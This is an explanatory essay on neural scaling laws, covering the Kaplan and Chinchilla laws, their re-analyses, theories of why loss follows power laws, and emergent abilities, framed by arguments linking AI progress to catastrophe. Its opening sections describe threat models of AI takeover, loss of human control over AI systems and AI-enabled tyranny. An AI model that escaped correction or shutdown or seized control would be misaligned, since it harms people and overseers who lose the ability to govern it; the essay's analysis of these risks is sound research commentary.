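# Neural scaling laws, the limits of extrapolating AI capabilities, and how far AI models resemble human brains

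## The two premises and the terms needed to discuss them

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate the error of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, to its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to smaller training runs and use them to estimate the results of larger ones. The laws matter outside engineering because they support an argument about the future of AI. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises. The first is that the ability of AI systems keeps growing along a known curve, and the second is that systems far enough along that curve can do whatever human minds do, or more. The conclusion is that loss of human control, human extinction and permanent tyranny become real possibilities.

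Some people reason from a trend in AI progress to a catastrophe. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running at roughly twice its earlier pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, AI might be less than a year from improving itself without human help, and that if this happened so quickly, everyone would probably die. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also reasons from a trend to systems that could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The article adds that many of the premises remain contested, and that even most people who share the worry expect such dangers in years rather than months.

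The dispute over scaling is about whether more computing power, more data and better training will keep producing more capable systems, and for how long. The dispute over brains and understanding is about what that improvement implies about how AI systems compare with human minds, since a system might keep improving at everything researchers measure and still lack something that people have. Resolving these disputes would not settle whether capable systems would cause a catastrophe. That also depends on what goals the systems pursue, who directs them and whether safeguards hold, so a person can accept both premises and still expect things to go well.

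Extinction means the death of every human being. Loss of control means that people may well be alive but can no longer correct, replace or switch off the AI systems that decide what happens to them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes of humanity passing a "full point of no return". Permanent tyranny is rule by a person or small group whom nobody can ever remove, because AI systems do the work of the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders. It requires obedient machines, so progress in making AI follow instructions does nothing to rule it out. All of these outcomes are dystopian because they are terrible and nobody can undo them. A coup, or a disaster that kills millions, is not dystopian in this sense unless it leads to one of them.

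### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes the answer on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* traces the idea to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose perceptron of the late 1950s adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. Current language models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

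A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by Gwern prompted by OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, uses the example sentence *Jefferson was President after Washington*. If each word is one token, a model given the first four words outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program compares these probabilities with the right answer, which is the token that comes next in the text. It then calculates how a slight change in each parameter would have altered the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

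The error at a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If *Washington* got a probability of one in four, the error is ln 4, or about 1.39. At one in two it is about 0.69, and if the model was certain of the token it is zero. Loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of these errors over text the model did not see in training, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of 4, so on average the model does as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

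No model could reduce the loss to zero, because the earlier words don't always determine the next one. After *Jefferson was President after*, a writer could just as well put *Adams* as *Washington*, since both held the office before Jefferson. The part of the loss that comes from this uncertainty is called the irreducible loss. Nobody knows how large it is for real text, as OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges.

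OpenAI tracks its models by log-perplexity, which is simply the loss again, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 stood at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. (Such figures allow comparison only on the same text, cut into tokens in the same way.)

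Gwern explains how such small differences in loss can accompany such large changes in ability. The easy gains come first. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to predict a character (a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2). Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers that to around 5. Learning spelling lowers it further, as does learning that *Washington* tends to appear near *Jefferson*. Putting the two presidents in the right order is harder and lowers the loss less. In a sentence about a woman called Janelle, a model that always picks *she* beats one that chooses between *he* and *she* at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Keeping a person in a story dead ten sentences after their death lowers the loss by far less still. People achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and according to Gwern, the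 last reductions towards that figure require causal reasoning, common sense and some grasp of other people's intentions.

Gwern did not find this reasoning convincing by itself. There might not be enough of the necessary text, or models might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its loss kept falling as the earlier formulas had predicted.

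Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or a person scores them, and training raises the probability of the outputs that earned a reward. Pretraining favours *Washington* only because somebody wrote it there, but a reward could favour any correct answer to "Who held office before Jefferson?", however the model phrased it. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw out abilities that the model already gained in pretraining. It also acknowledges that letting a model write out intermediate reasoning greatly increases what the model can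 do without changing its perplexity. Loss therefore does not measure a good deal of what makes current systems useful.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

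Both measures are limited by the tasks they use. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was any good. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. METR, which runs the time-horizon measurements, agrees at least in part. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. A benchmark score is therefore decent evidence about work that resembles the benchmark's tasks, but weaker evidence about other work.

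### The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more compute and data, with known methods, will bring neural networks to human-level ability or beyond. Gwern distinguishes a strong version from a weak one. On the strong version, once researchers have a sufficiently general design, they need only train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. On the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one at a time, though they can scale up each one once it works.

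Much of the hypothesis's appeal comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In 1997, a program using massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

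The bitter lesson is a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis, though people often cite it as if the two were the same. Sutton argues for search and learning over hand-coded knowledge, but his argument does not show that predicting text is the right thing to learn, or that any particular amount of compute is enough. He ends by asking for agents that can make discoveries as people do, instead of agents that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on human writing looks rather like the second kind.

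### Three claims about scaling

"Scaling works" can mean that loss falls predictably, that abilities rise predictably, or that scaling will reach human-level ability. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about loss has the strongest support. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most of the laws are power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size, data or compute shrinks a part of the loss by the same factor. They also found exceptions: networks that process graphs show no stable law, and some alternative designs for language models scale erratically. Scaling laws relate loss to size, data or compute, not to time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measure change per year when they report that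 OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger budgets or better methods could produce that acceleration even if the scaling laws still hold.

Predicting abilities is harder than predicting loss. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not be predicted from the trend in smaller models. OpenAI says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Abilities can also improve while loss barely changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length.

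Ability itself also follows regular trends. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth of the time horizon much better than a straight line for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. But the smoothness of a trend is not evidence of what caused it. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical reading of METR's chart from May 2026, credits much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification. If that is right, the trend is only partly evidence about scaling.

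None of these curves shows where human-level ability lies. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a model may surpass people in one kind of work long before it matches them in another. Transformer reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but that prominent researchers think it will not be enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models alone will not produce human-level AI, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever holds that the field is back in an "age of research". Both views are consistent with every published loss curve.

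### Three senses of "like a brain"

The word "like" is also ambiguous in the dispute over whether AI models are like brains. In one sense, it refers to similar internal activity. Suppose a volunteer reads *Jefferson was President after Washington* in a brain scanner while a model processes the same words. If the numbers inside the model help predict the recorded brain signals, the model is like the brain in this sense. A brain score measures how accurate those predictions are.

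A model can also resemble a brain in how it learns. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to be eligible for a Florida driving licence, whereas the software in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. This is a difference in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. People also keep learning, while a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s turned out to match how the brain's dopamine system works.

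The question of understanding is whether the model has any grasp that Jefferson and Washington were people, that one presidency follows another, and that the reversed sentence would be false. Gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicted every text as well as a person does. Advocates of "world models", systems that learn how actions lead to consequences, suspect that language models don't grasp cause and effect well enough.

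A model could resemble the brain in one sense but not in another, for instance if its activity closely tracked brain signals but it had been trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The argument about catastrophe does not strictly need resemblance in any of these senses, because a system unlike a brain in every respect could still outdo people at research or war. Resemblance is instead indirect evidence about how far scaling can go. Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis relies on the observation that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains, while people who think evolution gave humans some further ingredient expect language models to hit a ceiling. A match in brain activity bears least on the argument, and understanding probably bears most, since a system that only reproduced surface patterns should fail in situations unlike its training data, such as an attempt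 to seize control of a society.

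## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

To make a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record each model's final loss. They choose a formula with a few constants and use a program to find the values that best fit the recorded losses. They can then use the formula to estimate a planned model's loss from its size and amount of training data before paying to train it. This is useful because a laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

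Most of these formulas are power laws. Loss is proportional to C^−κ, where C is compute and κ (kappa) is a small positive number, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−κ. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line is easy to extend, which accounts for the popularity of extrapolating this way and for some of its failures.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

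Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, credit two teams with the foundations: Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and then a group at OpenAI. The OpenAI group, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When one resource was scarce and the others plentiful, loss fell as

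- N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters
- D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- C^−0.050, where C is training compute.

Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that, as compute C grows, model size should grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to larger models needing fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The split favors model size even though, by Kaplan's exponents, loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Developers followed this advice and built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained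 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

Two years later a DeepMind team decided that these models were far too large for their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

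L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People usually call the equation the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it.

### How to split a budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Running the model on a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. So C ≈ 6ND, and with a fixed budget a larger model has to read less text: D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves only N to choose. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

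αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. At any other split, the developer could lower the loss for free by moving compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b, where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and size and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, and all three estimates were far below 0.73. They got 0.46 from the formula. The other two methods did not rely on it. Taking the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Training a range of model sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and finding the size with the lowest loss gave 0.49.

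The team then tested the result using Gopher's compute budget of about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. Their methods put the best model size for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size, on every part of a large collection of test texts. Because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, its training data was more likely to include the test texts. The team therefore put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, on which Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

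### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The OpenAI group had used the same long schedule for all its runs, so when it measured a model partway through, the learning rate was still high. The model therefore looked worse than it would have after a short run with a schedule to match.

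Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They began by imitating the 2020 set-up and found that the best model size grew as C^0.84. (The OpenAI group's raw figure was 0.88, which a later adjustment brought down to 0.73.) Then they corrected one thing at a time:

- Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which the OpenAI group had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71.
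- Shortening the warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. For some small models the old warmup had lasted longer than the whole ideal training run.
- Matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the learning rate and other settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with no gradual fall in the learning rate at all.

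The DeepMind team was right about the split but mostly wrong about why its predecessors had missed it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) identifies a related cause. The OpenAI group did not count embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into numbers. In tiny models, this table holds most of the parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to simulate training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020, left out the embedding parameters, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73.

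When Porian and colleagues reproduced the faulty law, the fitted line accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size. Nobody could have told from the small runs alone that the line had the wrong slope, and the industry relied on it to train oversized models for two years.

### The 2024 re-analysis

The constants in the Chinchilla law imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the 20 that the team used to train Chinchilla and the roughly 20 that their two other methods gave. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 data points from a published graph. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour.

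They found that the published constants fitted these points badly. The published range for the exponent a, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. It would have taken about 600,000 training runs to get a range that narrow, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind team confirmed that the cause was its fitting program, which had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the program stopped searching too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made the fit worse still, because it inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

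The new fit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The re-analysis changed most of the numbers behind the practical advice but strengthened the advice itself, because the formula now agrees with the other two methods. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio of 20 holds whichever count is used.

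### A worked example

Chinchilla has N = 70 billion parameters and was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants as Hoffmann and colleagues printed them, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.08. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.16. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94, or a perplexity of about 6.9. About 0.25 of the loss is reducible.

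To see what more compute would bring, put the best N and D for each budget back into the law. As Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out, both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the law depends on compute alone:

L(C) = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α+β) and K is a constant

With the printed constants, κ = 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, a 30% reduction. For a model like Chinchilla, this lowers the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86 and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.4. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about 90 times.

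The same sums with the corrected constants come out rather differently:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss of a model like Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible part of that loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share of the reducible part that ten times the compute removes | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible part | about 90 times | about 49 times |

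The two fits' estimates of Chinchilla's loss are within 2% of each other, but their estimates of how much of that loss can still be removed differ by more than a third.

### The scaling paradox

Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, about 30%, so researchers can use small experiments to predict the gain from a larger training run. But each 30% reduction costs ten times as much as the one before. If halving the reducible loss takes 90 times the compute, halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original amount.

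The philosopher Toby Ord calls this tension the scaling paradox. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord's essay for the research group Forethought, uses the 2020 law, under which loss falls with compute C as C^−0.050. Halving the loss then takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, whereas computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow much faster than the third power. Ord concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that AI developers had already achieved one such halving, that a second would take another millionfold increase in compute, and that a third would probably be out of reach.

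The figure of a million is less reliable than it looks. It comes from a law with no irreducible term, which Kaplan and colleagues said must eventually fail, and it covers a fall in loss from 6 to 3, most of which all but very weak models have already made. Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of it is 0.97, far below the irreducible loss of 1.69. Halving the reducible part takes 90 times the compute. Ord also observes that the DeepMind team's curve flattens more than a power law should, and treats this as worse news still, but a power law plus a constant irreducible loss flattens in just this way on a logarithmic graph.

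Ord's basic point still holds under the Chinchilla law, since halving the reducible loss takes 90 times as much compute, which is still a large increase. According to Forethought, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. With the printed Chinchilla constants, a 70-fold increase removes about 48% of the reducible loss, so each generation came close to halving it. This assumes that compute was split well between model size and data, which was not the case for GPT-3. Users found those improvements large. Whether a halving is worth 70 or 90 times the money depends on the abilities that come with it, and these laws predict only loss.

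According to Ord, the laboratories were impressed anyway because AI training was still cheap in 2020. Costs could rise several thousandfold and a large company could still afford them, and the prize might be a system that could do more than half of all human work. Lu adds that a steady pace of improvement needs either ever-larger budgets or repeated doublings in how efficiently hardware and software use them.

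### Why a power law at all

A fitted curve is safer to extend if somebody knows why it has its shape. The DeepMind team had some theory suggesting that α and β should each be about one half, but they measured 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

The most exact explanation so far concerns data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from two properties of text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as a reader sees more of the preceding ones. If the reader sees n tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^−γ. The other is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them, which happens as n^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Chinchilla law.)

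A model can learn from a link between words only if its training text is long enough to distinguish the link from chance. A modest amount of text is enough to show that *Washington* tends to appear a few words from *Jefferson*, but detecting a link between words several pages apart takes far more. With P tokens of training text, chance variation is about 1/√P, so the model can use links up to a distance of roughly P^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives a reducible loss that falls as a power law, P^(−γ/(2β)). The exponent is calculated entirely from measurements of the text, with no adjustable parameters.

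Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia articles and on simple children's-style stories, and the measured slopes closely matched the predicted ones. This is strong but limited evidence, since most theories of scaling let the exponent be fitted to the results afterwards. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance. It also covers only the case in which data is the bottleneck, so it does not explain why loss falls with model size. The measurement of γ relies on trained models, because counting every possible sequence of words directly is impossible.

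Another explanation, from Michaud and colleagues in 2023, is that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the kth most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k^(1+s), for some positive number s. Once a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining errors come from the rarer ones, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^s. Loss falls smoothly because the model learns thousands of small skills one after another, even if it learns each one suddenly.

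Liu and colleagues (2025) instead explain the fall in loss by how the network represents information. Models represent more features of the world than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features overlap and interfere with one another, and a larger model has more dimensions to spread them across. Cagnetta and colleagues note that this can produce a power law in the loss even when the data contain none.

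These accounts could all be partly true. Changing the training text should change the slope if the exponent comes from the statistics of language or the frequency of skills, but should matter much less if it comes from crowding inside the network. The line could still bend under any of these accounts, because rare skills and long-distance links might thin out faster in a range nobody has reached.

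### Where extrapolation fails

E, the loss that no model of any size could beat, is the constant that matters most at large scale, and small runs determine it least reliably. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, about 90 times Chinchilla's compute brings the loss down to 1.81. Besiroglu and colleagues, fitting the same experiments, put E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Their fit therefore leaves almost no room for progress at a loss where the original fit still leaves a great deal.

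The shape of the formula adds to the uncertainty. The Chinchilla law adds a term for size to a term for data, which implies that an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. A group at Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured this on two large sets of training runs and found it to be false. Increasing size and data together helped more than the separate gains would suggest. They proposed a law with one more constant, k:

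L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

At k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. On Videau and colleagues' two main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45, but on the original Chinchilla measurements it was much closer to 1 and the new law did about as well as the old. Switching from the old law to the new one lowered the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03 on one main set and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the other. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they could not distinguish a slowly shrinking term from a fixed floor, and they do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable.

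Changing the data or the design of the model can also change the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on another web collection and on computer code, and the exponent for model size stayed near one half. But DeepSeek's researchers found that better text favours fewer tokens per parameter. Nearly all the Chinchilla runs used less than one full pass through their training text, so the law does not cover models trained repeatedly on the same text, which may become necessary if fresh text runs short. Sengupta and colleagues report that image networks level off at very high compute, and that ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same parameters in each layer, shows negative scaling. The best design for small models may not be the best for large ones. Lu, however, points out that the basic relation between compute and loss has held up well with new designs and less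 precise arithmetic.

The line can also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their results, with the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data giving different projections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, valid within the fitted range.

Caballero and colleagues built bends into the formula in 2022. Their broken neural scaling law is a series of straight segments, on logarithmic axes, with smooth joins. For one input x and one bend it is

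y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Well below x = d the slope is −c₀, and well above it the slope is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how sharp the bend is, and a is the floor. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, May 2026) extends the formula to several inputs at once, including model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. The extended formula can also describe scores that improve and then get worse, as happens when a model is trained too many times on a small dataset. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolations than earlier formulas gave.

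Flexible formulas have drawbacks. Videau and colleagues found that a rival law with nine constants was harder to fit than their own with six and, in most of their tests, less accurate. No formula, however flexible, can locate a bend that doesn't show in the runs so far.

### How far the predictions have reached

Chinchilla was a long extrapolation, using about 190 times as much compute as the largest of the nine fixed budgets, which was 3 × 10²¹ operations. However, it tested the recommended split of compute between model size and data, and it succeeded in the sense that it beat Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale and that they had none at intermediate scales.

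Videau and colleagues tested predictions of the loss itself, extrapolating less far, on three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest run in their own set. The Chinchilla law missed by 5.2% on average and their own law by 0.7%. On a loss near 2, an error of 5% is about 0.1, which is more than a model like Chinchilla would gain from a 25-fold increase in compute. The Chinchilla law had been accurate to 0.8% within the fitted range, so its good fit there was little guide to its accuracy outside that range. Predictions are safer if a developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and extends a simple power law in compute, as DeepSeek did. Near the best ratio, this method missed the runs that used the most compute by only about 0.8%. In one example, Caballero and colleagues extrapolated accurately to scales ten times larger in several inputs at once.

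Forethought puts GPT-4's compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 6,000 times the largest budget the DeepMind team fixed for its experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from its own smaller runs, each using at most about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

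## Predicting abilities from loss

OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but loss doesn't measure whether a model can write a working program or pass a law exam. Forecasting such abilities requires a second step, predicting scores on particular tasks from loss, and the evidence that this step works is much weaker.

Loss is a poor guide to individual abilities partly because it is an average over every kind of text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's average loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.1. The probability it gives the right answer rises from about 14% to about 90%, but its overall loss falls by less than 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. Loss also improves with every small rise in the probability of the right token, whereas most benchmarks give credit only for a completely right answer.

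### Sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of cases in which models scored no better than guessing until training compute passed some threshold, then scored well above chance. In many of these cases, the model received a few worked examples and had to answer a new question without further training.

On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. A technique could also be emergent in this sense. Getting a model to write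 out its intermediate steps improved its answers to maths problems only above roughly 10²³ operations.

Extrapolating from smaller models' scores can wrongly suggest that scale doesn't help with a task. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model and Chinchilla both failed to beat chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and proposed a different kind of model as a remedy. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it beat chance.

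Wei and colleagues thought the thresholds could change, since better data or training might produce the same ability in a smaller model. But they claimed that nobody could have predicted the thresholds by extrapolating from smaller models. If the same is true of dangerous abilities, a developer could train one into a model without having seen any sign of it in earlier models.

### All-or-nothing scoring

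Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model's average loss per token of an answer is ℓ, it gets each token right with a probability of about e^(−ℓ). If the errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of the answer right with a probability of about e^(−Lℓ). As models grow, ℓ can fall smoothly while this probability stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

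The same thing happens with any task that fails if a single step goes wrong. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, success on a 50-step task rises from about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) to about 60% (0.99⁵⁰):

| Accuracy per step | Average number of right steps out of 50 | Chance of getting all 50 right | Task length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% | about 14 steps |
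| 97% | 48.5 | 21.8% | about 23 steps |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95.1% | about 693 steps |

Between the 90% and 99% rows, the accuracy on each step rises by only a tenth, but the ability seems to appear suddenly when measured by completed tasks. Small benchmarks exaggerate the effect. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, a model with a 0.5% chance of completing each one has about a 60% chance of scoring zero.

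Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped with model size when they gave credit only for exact answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens in the same answers needed correcting. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got exact answers more often than chance.

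They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the reported jumps. Two scores accounted for over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled emergent. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option above all the others. Some of LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also produced jumps deliberately. In networks that reconstruct small images, the error fell smoothly with size, but the ability appeared suddenly when the team counted only the images with an error below a cutoff.

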